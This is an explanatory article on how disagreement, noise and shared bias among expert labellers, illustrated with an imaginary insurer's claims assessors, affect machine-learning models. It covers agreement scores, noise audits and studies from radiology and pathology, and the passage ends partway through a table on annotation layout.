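# Quality and bias when many experts in a large organisation label data and give feedback for machine learning

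## What do experts supply, and how does it change a model?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rules from examples. To build a system that finds tumours in scans, engineers collect scans on which radiologists have marked the tumours, then adjust a model step by step until its output matches the marks. These marks are labels. A label is the answer a person attaches to an item, either for a model to learn from or to test it against. Almost anyone can label pictures of cats, but scans, insurance claims and benefit applications must be labelled by experts, people whose training or job qualifies them to make the judgement. Experts also give feedback, which is any judgement of a model's own output, such as a correction, a rating, a choice between two drafts or an edit made without comment.

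A large organisation may have hundreds of such experts in different offices and ranks. Their disagreements, and the mistakes they sometimes share, affect the software. For example, an imaginary insurer has 200 claims assessors in five offices. For each claim, an assessor marks "pay" or "refer for investigation", and the company wants a model that makes the same decision. Later it adds an assistant that drafts letters to customers, and the assessors rate and correct the drafts.

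### From one claim to a changed model

A customer files an insurance claim for a kitchen flooded by a burst pipe. The assessor sees that the policy is three weeks old and the only receipt is handwritten, and clicks "refer". The click adds a row to a database containing the details of the claim, the word "refer" and, if the company is careful, the assessor's identity and the date.

Engineers use such rows to train a classifier, a model that sorts items into fixed classes. They turn each claim into numbers, such as the amount, the age of the policy and earlier claims. In the simplest version, the model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is "refer". Suppose this probability is 0.30 at first for the pipe claim. The training program computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model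 gave to the assessor's answer. Here that is −ln 0.30, about 1.20; if the assessor had clicked "pay", it would have been −ln 0.70, about 0.36. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. This raises the estimate for this claim and for other claims with young policies and handwritten receipts. After tens of thousands of claims, the weights change little.

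If 1,000 claims have identical inputs and assessors referred 600 of them, the total penalty is smallest when the model outputs 0.6 for each. The model therefore estimates how often this company's assessors refer such claims, regardless of whether the claims were fraudulent. If one office refers similar claims twice as often as another and the customer's postcode is among the inputs, the model can reproduce that difference too.

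The letter-writing assistant is a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Here an assessor's correction does the work of the label, and Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that engineers can use a single edit in three ways:

- As a text to copy. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the edited letter when it has the same claim file as input. Engineers call such further training of an existing model fine-tuning.
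- As a comparison. The assessor changed the draft, so presumably the edited letter is better, and training raises its probability relative to the draft's.
- As a cost. A program counts the small insertions, deletions and substitutions between draft and final letter, and training steers the model towards drafts that need fewer.

An assessor in a hurry may fix a wrong sum but leave a rude opening line. A model trained to copy the edited letter then learns the rude opening too, whereas training on a comparison of the two versions requires only that the edit improved the letter. Misra and colleagues prove that each method has trade-offs that depend on the users and the data. In their experiments with simulated users, the best results came from training several models in different ways and choosing among them as new edits came in.

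### What each kind of input carries

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides the work into labelling, evaluating and producing new material. An assessor might label a claim, grade a letter and rewrite another letter in the same afternoon. The forms below are ordered roughly from least effort to most.

| Input | What a model gets from it | What it leaves out |
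|---|---|---|
| Silent acceptance or editing: the assessor sends the draft unchanged, or alters it without comment | A hint that the draft would do, or a changed text | Whether anybody read the draft; why the text changed |
| Thumbs up or down | One overall verdict | Which part was good or bad |
| Class label: "pay" or "refer" | A target for a classifier | Doubt, reasons, and any answer not on the list |
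| Correction: the assessor flags an error and supplies the right answer | The error and a better version | Faults the assessor let stand |
| Preference comparison: which of two letters is better | An order between two answers | How much better, and whether either was acceptable |
| Rubric grade: marks against a written list of criteria | A score on each criterion | Whatever the list omits |
| Written reason | The consideration behind the judgement | A number that training can use directly |

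Leaving a draft unchanged is the feedback that takes experts the least effort to give, and it is the hardest to interpret. Misra and colleagues treat an unchanged draft as an "empty edit" with a cost of zero, the best possible result. In an office with a long queue of claims, an unchanged letter may only mean that it was tolerable or that nobody checked it.

A less obvious defect of edits is that they can add information the model never had. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examines medical notes that an AI product drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients, and that clinicians then edited. Using a collection of 30,000 consultations, it estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that nothing in the model's input supports. The clinician may have seen a new test result or spoken to a colleague. At the insurer, an assessor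 might telephone the plumber and add to the letter that the pipe had corroded. The sentence is true and the customer should have it. But the model has no record of the phone call, so a model that learns to imitate the letter learns to make up plausible details about pipes.

Jeong and colleagues then tested how training on such edits affects a model. Real edits are confidential, so they had a language model simulate them on hospital discharge summaries, using summaries by real clinicians as a guide. Training on all the edits made the model's drafts closer to what clinicians write but also increased the unsupported content. When the researchers filtered out unsupported edits and those reflecting one clinician's personal style, much of the improvement remained and the drafts stayed largely faithful to the record. The 45% estimate comes from real use, but the size of the training effect with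 real edits is still unknown.

Class labels also lose information when they group different cases together. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, cite a widely used dataset of mushrooms whose labels come from a field guide. Its creator sensibly put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class, but people using the data today can't tell them from mushrooms known to be poisonous. A "refer" label with no reason attached has the same problem. The assessor may have ignored the guidance, the guidance may be vague, or the file may lack a document that would settle the matter. Harvey and colleagues separate these causes because they need different remedies. For example, retraining the assessor won't help if a document is missing.

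Preference comparisons have been popular with developers of language models, who typically use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Written reasons provide more information but take longer. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training from human feedback, reports that labellers needed about three times as long to write feedback as to state a preference. It also found little work at the time on using such comments in training.

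### Testing a model on the labels of the people who taught it

Before training, engineers set aside some of the labelled claims. They then run the trained model on these claims and count how often it matches the assessors. This test can detect a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not an error that the assessors share.

Suppose all five offices habitually refer any claim with a handwritten receipt, and investigators clear nearly all of these claims. The labels on both the training and test claims reflect the habit, so the model learns it and scores 95%, with each needless referral counted as correct. A better model that paid those claims would score lower. High agreement among the assessors doesn't rule out this problem because, as Harvey and colleagues stress, people can agree while misreading the concept in the same way. Only evidence from outside the labels, such as the investigators'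 findings, would expose the habit.

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports an eleven-month study of how radiology managers at a large American hospital assessed five diagnostic tools. All five had scored well against experts' labels in published tests, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them on its own cases in 2019. One manager complained that a tool for outlining brain tumours "takes half the scalp with it".

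That result looked like plain failure, but other cases were harder to interpret. The hospital's answer key consisted mostly of the opinions of one or two of its own radiologists, and a manager wondered whether the hospital's standards differed from the ones the developers had used. Before the trial of the chest X-ray tool, managers had moved one condition, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal". So part of the gap may have been a difference between two groups of experts. But Lebovitz and colleagues emphasise that the labels record a radiologist's conclusion and omit the practices radiologists use to handle doubt, such as ordering another kind of scan or a biopsy.

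The tools are old now, but better models still depend on the answer key. Högberg and colleagues mention a team that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. The team then merged the types into five, retrained on the same pixels and got 92%. The more relevant figure depends on whether a mission planner needs the finer distinctions. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several sets of labels for the same task and comparing the results, though they admit this costs more.

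### Noise and bias

Labels contain two kinds of error, noise and bias, and adding labellers affects them differently. Noise is variation between judgements that should be the same. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who co-wrote a book on noise, described it to McKinsey Quarterly as "unwanted variability within a system of judgments". Bias is error that, on average, goes in one direction.

Go back to the flooded kitchen and suppose that four assessors estimate the repair at £3,980, £4,340, £4,460 and £4,820. The work turns out to cost £4,000. Their average is £4,400, so the bias is £400. Around that average the estimates deviate by −420, −60, +60 and +420. The mean of the squared deviations is 90,000, and its square root, £300, is the noise. Measured against the true cost, the errors are −20, 340, 460 and 820, and the mean of their squares is 250,000. That is exactly 160,000 + 90,000:

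**mean squared error = bias² + noise²**

The identity always holds. Each assessor's error is the bias plus that assessor's deviation. Squaring this sum gives bias², deviation² and a cross term, and the cross terms cancel across assessors because the deviations average to zero.

Now let the company average the estimates of *n* assessors. If their deviations are independent, noise² shrinks to noise²/*n*. Usually they are not quite independent. A misleading photograph pushes everybody's estimate up on one claim, and an optimistic builder's quote pulls everybody's down on the next. If *r* is the correlation between two assessors' deviations across many claims, the average keeps noise² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*), which never falls below *r* × noise². With the figures above and *r* = 0.2:

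| Assessors averaged | Noise left, independent | Noise left, *r* = 0.2 | Bias left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £300 | £300 | £400 |
| 4 | £150 | £190 | £400 |
| 25 | £60 | £144 | £400 |
| 200 | £21 | £135 | £400 |

Going from 25 assessors to the whole workforce improves precision by £9 in the correlated case and does not change the bias. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) reproduces an interview in which Kahneman says that having twelve underwriters assess one risk "would eliminate the noise" but leave the bias. He is right about the bias but slightly overstates the reduction in noise, because twelve independent judges still leave 29% of it, and judges who share habits leave more.

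Pooling yes-or-no labels can increase errors. If each of five independent assessors has a 60% chance of wrongly referring a sound claim, their majority vote refers it 68% of the time.

Training does some averaging by itself, because a classifier fits the typical label over many similar claims. Independent noise in the labels mostly means that the company needs more of them. Bias passes into the model whole. That is no reason to dismiss noise, which can be very large: when Kahneman's team examined a real insurer, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference between claims adjusters' payouts on identical claims was 43%. Executives in a separate survey expected about 10%. (In the interview about underwriters Kahneman put the claims figure at about 58%, so the exact number is best held loosely.)

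### Experts with another job to do

Much of the research on labelling concerns crowdwork, in which strangers do small paid tasks online. About 49,000 crowdworkers from 167 countries labelled ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The insurer has only 200 assessors and cannot quickly hire many more, and every hour they spend labelling is an hour they cannot spend on claims. Expert judgement is also slow. When Jeong and colleagues asked nurse practitioners to check simulated edits, 75 judgements took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each. Seven of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that limits such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly.

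Experts' labels also reflect where they work. Högberg and colleagues note that hospitals may use the same label somewhat differently, and that developers may prefer labels from elite hospitals. At the insurer, "refer" could mean "I suspect fraud" in one office and "this is above my payment limit" in another. Rank may also matter. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition (2020)*, a study of data-labelling projects, found that hierarchy and clients' demands shaped how workers interpreted the data. Those workers labelled for outside clients, so the finding applies to salaried specialists only by analogy, but an assessor whose manager can see each label has obvious reasons to conform to the manager's views.

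Confidentiality makes all this hard to study, because outsiders seldom see real claims or patient notes, let alone who changed what. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller, Wolf and colleagues (2021) noted that few studies had examined labelling by domain experts. Some of the teams they studied revised their labels as they went, and some improvised, instead of starting from a fixed set.

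Machine-learning papers often use the word "expert" without defining it. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 publications on machine-learning systems that invoked expertise. In 51 they found no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert or non-expert, and in 29 they could not infer a definition either. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Papers that did give a basis for expertise usually cited a qualification or a job, which can miss relevant knowledge. In one project on predicting violence from Twitter posts, local residents recognised gang-related details that trained social-work students did not. The review searched only titles, and only in English, so its counts describe a sample of the field.

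Díaz and Smith also found that the publications rarely mentioned pay, and that experts mostly supplied data or facts. Experts helped decide what the system should predict in only four instances. If asked, an assessor at the insurer might have pointed out that the usual response to a handwritten receipt is to phone the plumber, rather than to choose "pay" or "refer".

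## How much do experts disagree, and how is that measured?

An insurer normally pays for one assessor per claim, so its records contain almost no evidence of how often another assessor would have decided differently. To find out, it must give the same claims to more than one assessor. Suppose two assessors independently label the same 100 claims. They both mark the same 10 claims "refer" and the same 80 "pay". Each also refers 5 claims that the other would pay, so they agree on 90 of the 100.

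The 90% agreement rate overstates how consistently the assessors judge claims, because most claims are unremarkable. Two assessors who clicked "pay" almost every time without opening the file would also agree almost every time. Researchers therefore usually adjust inter-annotator agreement (how often different people give the same item the same label) for the agreement expected by chance.

### Cohen's kappa

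The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the best-known correction in 1960. Each assessor in the example referred 15 claims. If each had picked those 15 at random, both would refer a given claim with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and both would pay it with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Chance alone would therefore produce 74.5% agreement. That leaves 25.5 points to be gained by judgement, and the assessors gained 15.5 of them:

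**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Now take another pair of assessors, who also agree on 90 claims but refer far fewer:

| | Both "refer" | Both "pay" | Only one refers | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 10 | 80 | 5 each | 90% | 74.5% | 0.61 |
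| Carla and Dev | 1 | 89 | 5 each | 90% | 88.7% | 0.11 |

Carla and Dev each refer 6 claims. If they chose them at random, they would still be expected to agree on 88.7% of claims, so their 90% agreement is barely better than chance. Ben refers 10 of the 15 claims that Anna refers, while Dev refers only 1 of Carla's 6. Carla and Dev's labels would therefore give very little consistent guidance to a model that has to learn which claims need investigating.

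Some statisticians think kappa understates agreement here. Part of the drop comes from the claims, since a batch with few suspicious files tends to produce a low kappa even if the assessors are careful. Other scores define chance differently. Bennett's S treats every label as equally likely, so chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is 50%, and both pairs score 0.80. Gwet's AC1, designed for lopsided data, ranks Carla and Dev slightly higher, at 0.89 compared with 0.87 for Anna and Ben. Because a company could pick whichever score looks best, it is safer to publish the four counts, along with how often one assessor refers a claim that the other also referred.

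### Choosing a score

Cohen's kappa works for two people who label the same items. Fleiss' kappa works for more people and measures observed agreement as the share of pairs who agree. If three of four assessors refer a claim and one pays it, three of the six possible pairs agree, so observed agreement on that claim is 0.5. Different people may label different claims, but every claim needs the same number of labels.

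Offices rarely get the same number of labels for every item. People go on leave, and one claim ends up with four labels and the next with two. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, can be calculated despite these gaps. It can also weight disagreements by severity. When assessors grade draft letters from 1 to 5, for example, a 4 against a 5 should count less than a 1 against a 5.

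James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these scores, advises starting from the type of label, the number of labellers and whether any labels are missing. For the insurer, that comes to roughly this:

| What the assessors produce | Score |
|---|---|
| "Pay" or "refer", two people, no gaps | Cohen's kappa |
| "Pay" or "refer", same number of labels on every claim | Fleiss' kappa |
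| Categories or grades, with gaps | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Grades from 1 to 5, two people, no gaps | Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses |
| Repair costs in pounds | Intraclass correlation, the share of variation that comes from real differences between claims |
| Suspicious passages marked in a document | F1, a measure of how far the marked passages coincide |

When two people label everything, alpha is nearly equal to Cohen's kappa, although James describes the two as equivalent. For Anna and Ben, alpha is 0.610 and kappa is 0.608, and the gap grows if one assessor refers much more often than the other. For repair costs, an ordinary correlation would be a misleading measure of agreement, because two assessors' estimates correlate perfectly even if one's are always exactly £500 higher than the other's.

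James also recommends reporting a confidence interval, which can change how a kappa from a small sample is interpreted. By the usual large-sample formula, Anna and Ben's kappa could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.39 to 0.83, and Carla and Dev's from −0.18 to 0.41. With 1,000 claims in the same proportions, Carla and Dev's range would shrink to between 0.02 and 0.21. Many papers instead describe kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", following a scale from 1977. Researchers have never agreed on the cut-offs, and the words mean little unless the reader also knows the mix of labels.

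### The noise audit

Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Noise* appeared in 2021, used a simpler measure for judgements expressed in money. For any two underwriters, the people who set insurance premiums, the researchers divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. The underwriters worked at the insurer whose claims adjusters differed by 43%, which is where Kahneman's interest began. They priced realistic invented cases, which according to Conversable Economist involved insuring financial firms against fraud. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise* dates the study to 2015 and puts the number of underwriters at 48.

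The median difference was 55%, or roughly $9,500 against $16,700, according to strategy+business. Here too, executives had expected about 10%. One senior executive estimated the annual cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, counting customers lost to high quotes and losses on contracts priced too low. Nobody seems to have published a calculation behind that estimate.

In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes similar disagreement at an investment firm, where analysts valued the same company from the same accounts and differed by 44% on average. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* describes an audit of seven experts who judged the disease risks of releasing a rare kingfisher into the wild. Their best guesses differed by 94% to 151%, depending on the disease, on a scale that cannot exceed 200%. These percentages exaggerate disagreement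 about small numbers, since guesses of 1% and 3% differ by 100%. Discussion between two rounds of estimates didn't bring the experts closer together, as noise rose for nine of the 20 quantities and fell for only seven.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

A large average difference doesn't tell the company what to fix. One assessor may be generous across the board, or two may react differently to particular kinds of claim. Suppose that Anna and Ben estimate the repair costs for a flooded kitchen and a storm-damaged roof:

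| | Kitchen | Roof | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | £4,700 | £5,900 | £5,300 |
| Ben | £3,300 | £6,100 | £4,700 |
| Average | £4,000 | £6,000 | £5,000 |

Anna's average is £300 above the joint average and Ben's is £300 below it. This is level noise, the difference in people's overall generosity or severity. If it were the only difference, Anna would be £600 above Ben on both claims. In fact she is £1,400 above him on the kitchen and £200 below him on the roof. After removing each person's level, £400 of deviation remains in every cell, and this is pattern noise. The total, called system noise, is the typical deviation from each claim's own average. Here the deviations are £700 on the kitchen and £100 on the roof. The mean of their squares is 250,000, so system noise is £500. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to cancer radiotherapy, gives the general rule:

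**system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²**

and 300² + 400² is indeed 500².

If Anna sees the kitchen again a month later and says £4,400, the change is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue or a rushed afternoon. *Precision in the Face of Noise* counts it as part of pattern noise. A company can distinguish occasion noise from a lasting opinion, such as Anna's view of kitchens, only by showing people the same item twice.

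Level noise and pattern noise need different remedies. Telling Anna that her figures run £300 high may fix level noise, but it won't fix pattern noise. For that, the company has to find out what she and Ben see differently in a wet kitchen.

### Running an audit

An audit needs no correct answers, only several people judging the same cases independently. The insurer could do it like this:

1. Experienced assessors who won't take part write 20 realistic claims. Each asks for a repair estimate as well as "pay" or "refer", because numbers reveal more than categories.
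2. Before anyone starts, executives write down how much difference they expect.
3. Forty assessors, eight from each office, judge all 20 claims separately and at the same time. EWOR, a business website with a practical guide to such audits, advises calling the exercise a "decision-making study", since few people enjoy being told that they are noisy. It also recommends promising that nobody in the organisation will see individual answers.
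4. Only after finishing all the claims do assessors explain which facts mattered to them. Asking earlier could change how they judge the next claim.
5. A month later they judge five of the claims again, mixed in with new ones.
6. An analyst compares all 780 possible pairs of assessors on each claim, then separates the noise into its parts.

The twenty claims and five repeats require 1,000 judgements in total, not counting the new claims that disguise the repeats. At ten minutes per judgement, each assessor needs about four hours.

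Experts' judgments can easily stop being independent. Sibony tells McKinsey Quarterly that if the boss gives a view first, the others gradually converge on it. Kahneman adds that case conferences could be ideal audits, but usually one person prepares the case and gives the others something to agree with. He also says many organisations already have signs of a noise problem and prefer not to look.

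An audit that uses written cases measures disagreement about a fixed file, which may be more or less than the disagreement in daily work. On a real claim, for example, Anna might telephone the plumber, which might bring her judgement closer to Ben's.

The same method works on labels for testing AI. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, had several people label questions that usually have one official answer. Noise in the labels shifted estimates of human performance by almost 10% in some cases, and of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4%. Their pattern noise figures cannot be compared with those from the insurance work, because one of their formulas measures how much the average answer varies between questions. They point out that this formula gives 0.49 even if everybody agrees that 60 statements are plausible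 and 40 are not.

### Pathologists and dividing cells

Pathologists count dividing cells, known as mitotic figures, to judge how aggressive a tumour is, but many other cells look similar. *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection* (Aubreville, Wilm and colleagues, 2023) describes how three experienced pathologists labelled these cells in 503 tumour samples from people and dogs. One pathologist searched every image twice, marking dividing cells and lookalikes. A model trained on those marks then proposed cells that the pathologist might have missed. A second pathologist labelled each candidate from a small cropped picture, without seeing the first pathologist's label, and a third decided the cases where the two disagreed.

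The first two pathologists disagreed on 19.98% of the candidate cells. The third labelled 52.5% of those disputed cells "dividing" and the rest "not dividing", but the split varied widely between tumours. The third pathologist called 70% of the disputed cells dividing in one canine skin tumour and only 22% in another canine cancer. A different third pathologist might have leaned the other way on those tumours.

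The published percentages imply a kappa of about 0.6 for the first two pathologists, who agreed on 80% of candidates. Anna and Ben had the same kappa with 90% agreement. The pathologists' lower agreement gave an equal kappa because their candidates were divided fairly evenly between the two labels, so chance would have produced only about 50% agreement.

The 20% figure leaves out most cells in a tumour, because they are obviously not dividing and the pathologists were not asked about them. The first pathologist could see the surrounding tissue, while the second saw only a patch about 30 micrometres wide, so some of the disagreement may come from missing context.

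### Radiologists reading the same X-rays twice

Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2022), in *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, gave six radiologists 100 chest X-rays from a Copenhagen hospital, with no information about the patients. Two radiologists had one or two years' experience, two had three to ten, and two had more than ten. All six labelled the images twice, at least three weeks apart, which also let the researchers measure intra-annotator consistency, or how often people repeat their own labels.

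The scheme contained descriptive labels, which name what is visible, and interpretive labels, which also name a cause. For example, "decreased translucency" means that part of the lung looks too white, while "infectious infiltrate" attributes a white patch to infection. The two beginners used "decreased translucency" on 31 to 51 images and "infectious infiltrate" on at most two. The two most experienced readers never used "decreased translucency" and used "infectious infiltrate" on 13 to 30 images.

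Agreement across all six readers was highest where the label required little interpretation. Li and colleagues measured positive agreement, which is how far readers matched on the images where at least one reader had used a label. It was 0.84 for decreased translucency and all the more specific labels beneath it combined, and 0.50 for infiltrates of every kind. The only single labels above 0.50 were a normal image, air around the lung and fluid around the lung.

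The researchers also reported a kappa adjusted for how common each label is, which is the same as Bennett's S for two readers and a yes-or-no label. On "infectious infiltrate", the beginners scored 0.96 and the experienced pair 0.24. The beginners scored high because they almost never used the label. They never both applied it to the same case, so their positive agreement was zero. The experienced readers sometimes did, though their positive agreement was still poor at 0.14.

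Individual readers were also inconsistent with themselves. The lowest score for one reader's agreement with their own answers across the two rounds was 0.26, for infiltrates of all kinds, which corresponds to giving the same answer on 63 images out of 100. Yet positive agreement for the same group of labels was above 0.5 for every reader. The conclusion that broad labels are more consistent therefore holds for positive agreement but not for the first score.

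Only two of the six readers were at each experience level, so the differences between levels may not be reliable. Still, the pattern suggests that the insurer is likely to get more consistent answers with the label "the only receipt is handwritten" than with "suspected fraud". However, the easier label may leave out what the company wants to know, as with the merged terrain types on Mars.

### Asking people how sure they are

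A second label costs as much as the first, so it would be useful if labellers could say when they were unsure. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen, 2026) tested whether they can, using 104 volunteers and 15 photographs of five underwater scenes in clear, cloudy and very murky water. Each volunteer outlined the objects in three photographs and gave every outline a confidence from 0 to 100%. The researchers compared the volunteers' outlines with reference outlines that annotators had drawn on clear images of the same scenes.

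In clear and cloudy water, confidence was weakly related to accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.26. This means that if two outlines were picked at random, the one with higher confidence was also more accurate about 63% of the time, ignoring ties. In very murky water, where a guide to accuracy would have been most valuable, the correlation was −0.01, so confidence was useless. Discarding the outlines with lower confidence did not improve the average individual result at any cut-off, because it also removed too many good ones.

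Confidence also depended on what people had seen before. Volunteers who saw the murky image without first seeing a clearer one reported about 55% confidence in the outlines they drew on it, compared with about 30% in the other groups. They also performed worse than the groups that had started with clear water. Perhaps seeing the clear scene made people realise how much they were missing in the murky one.

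Most volunteers were not experts, and only 21% had done this kind of outlining before. A claims assessor with ten years' experience may know the limits of their own expertise better than they did. But the study doesn't support using a confidence slider in place of a second opinion. The number of people who marked the same spot was a much better guide to whether an object was there than the volunteers' stated confidence.

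### Treating a label as a measurement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow from survey research and psychology, where it is routine to treat an answer as an imperfect measurement of something hidden. Their model starts from the true answer for an item and adds three sources of error:

- the item's difficulty, which affects everybody who labels it;
- the labeller's stable tendencies, such as carelessness or a gap in training;
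- the circumstances of the occasion, such as tiredness or a noisy room.

For questions where reasonable people differ, such as whether a letter sounds rude, they add a term for one labeller's lasting interpretation of one item. Stable tendencies roughly correspond to level noise, circumstances correspond to occasion noise, and lasting interpretations correspond to pattern noise other than occasion noise. Difficulty has no real counterpart in a noise audit, because a claim that misleads everybody in the same way produces no scatter.

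Chew and colleagues estimate these components with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which predicts the odds that a label is wrong. They assume that the labellers' effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and they estimate the curve's width rather than each labeller's effect separately. They do the same for items and occasions. A wide curve means that the source has a large effect on the odds of a wrong label.

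The study tested the method on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had written down their reasons. Two months later the same people judged everybody's labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were. If a label counted as wrong when it differed from the consensus, a typical label had about an 18% chance of being wrong. The log-odds of an error had a standard deviation of 0.74 across items, 0.30 across labellers and 0.22 across occasions. The chance of an error rose to 23% for a labeller one standard deviation more error-prone than average, and to 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average.

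The researchers then changed the definition, counting a label as wrong only if the person who gave it later rejected it. For the same items, the width for items fell to 0.05 and the width for labellers rose to 1.19. People mostly stood by their own readings of ambiguous sentences, even where others disagreed, and some rejected their earlier labels far more often than others did. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to having several stable interpretations than a single truth.

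That may be so, but four people are too few to give a reliable estimate of how much people vary. In a further model of who accepted whose labels, differences between items mattered almost as much as differences in the judges' strictness, with widths of 0.97 and 1.08 respectively. The regression also measures how often a labeller is wrong but not in which direction, so at the insurer, an assessor who refers too much could look identical to one who pays too much.

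The method needs several labels per item, and labellers who share items with one another. If each office handles only its own claims, a high referral rate in Leeds could mean strict assessors or suspicious claims, and regression can't separate the two explanations. Distinguishing a labeller's consistent habits from day-to-day variation also requires the same person to label some items more than once. Without these repeats, a simpler version of the method can still divide the variation between items and labellers. Chew and colleagues also suggest recording labellers' expertise and the time spent on each item, which the insurer's software could probably do already.

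### When everybody agrees and is wrong

None of these scores can reveal an error that all the assessors share, such as referring every claim with a handwritten receipt. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that low agreement sometimes reflects real ambiguity in the material. A sudden rise in kappa after the guidelines change may therefore not mean that the labels have improved, and someone should check which difficult distinctions, if any, the new version removed.

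The underwater photographs provide an example of such an error. Pooling the volunteers' outlines recovered every object in clear water and a surprising number in murky water. But in the upper half of the murkiest images, where objects were farther from the camera, nearly all the volunteers missed the same ones, so they agreed almost unanimously that there was nothing to mark there. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues could detect the mistake only because they had pictures of the same scenes in clear water.

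## What pushes many experts' labels in the same wrong direction?

The volunteers overlooked the same objects in murky water because the objects were barely visible. Experts can make equally uniform mistakes with a legible file in front of them, because they learned the same rules in training, receive the same instructions from head office and use the same labelling screen. Any of these can bias hundreds of labels in the same direction without showing up in a noise audit. To find the bias, a company can change one thing for a random half of the labellers, or compare the labels with evidence that the labellers did not produce.

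### What a profession teaches all its members

Radiologists commonly grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Its developers worked decades ago with white British patients. Everyone who trains on the scale learns to look for the same features and disregard the rest. *Artificial-Intelligence-Aided Radiographic Diagnostic of Knee Osteoarthritis* reports only a poor association between the grades and the severity of patients' symptoms, and a slight improvement when software helped with the grading.

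Data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people with arthritic knees or a high risk of them, suggest what the radiologists' grading scale misses. Black patients in the study reported knee pain 10.6 points worse than other patients on a 100-point scale. Differences in the radiologists' grades account for only 9% of that gap. A model trained to predict patients' own pain scores from the same X-rays accounted for 43% of it. The X-rays therefore show some sources of pain that the grades leave out, and two radiologists could agree perfectly on a grade while both ignored them. The model still predicted individual patients' pain weakly, and nobody could tell which features it was using.

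Doctors can also share an error that they weren't taught. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) built a model of patients' heart attack risk and looked for cases where doctors' testing decisions departed from it. The doctors might have had information that the model lacked, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the patients' later health to judge whether the doctors or the model had been right. Doctors tested many low-risk patients who didn't benefit and failed to test some high-risk ones. Financial incentives can't easily explain both mistakes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest, more tentatively, that doctors think about risk too simply and give too much weight to striking signs such as chest pain. A model trained on the doctors' decisions would learn to make the same mistakes.

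The insurer could look for such errors by having investigators examine a random sample of claims, including ones every assessor would pay. It could then check whether the warning signs assessors rely on predict what the investigators find.

### Examples that become the answer

A guideline usually explains a label with a rule and a few examples. Examples are easier to imitate than rules, so their accidental features can spread through the data. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) found this in 14 datasets of questions and puzzles for testing language models, written by crowdworkers who had read instructions containing examples. On average, 73% of the examples for a dataset followed a single pattern of wording, and so did about 60% of the items in the finished dataset.

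That might only show how people naturally ask such questions, so the researchers had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, from instructions with and without examples. For questions about the duration of events, 68% followed the "how long" pattern when the instructions contained examples and 38% when they did not. For questions about who or what a passage refers to, 32% began with "What is the name" when there were examples and 8% when there were none. So people would have written many of the "how long" questions anyway, but the examples led them to write more.

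Parmar and colleagues also found that models tended to score higher on test questions that fitted the pattern, so the tests overstated what the models could do. Those models are obsolete, and the larger ones were less affected even then, so we can infer little about current systems from the size of that effect. The experiment on people is more relevant today. Its participants were writing questions, though, and an assessor who chooses between "pay" and "refer" has no phrase to copy. The assessor can still copy the link between a feature of the example, such as a handwritten receipt, and the answer beside it.

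The insurer could detect this by writing two versions of its guideline, with the same rules but different examples, and giving each to a random half of the assessors. If the two halves label the same claims differently, the assessors are treating the examples as rules.

### The question and the screen

Survey researchers have long known that people answer differently depending on whether they are asked if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertising. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the design of a labelling task has similar effects on labels, and whether those effects carry over to models trained on them. In the study, 917 American crowdworkers labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. Only the layout of the task differed, and the researchers assigned it at random.

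| Layout | Labelled "offensive" | Labelled "hate speech" |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
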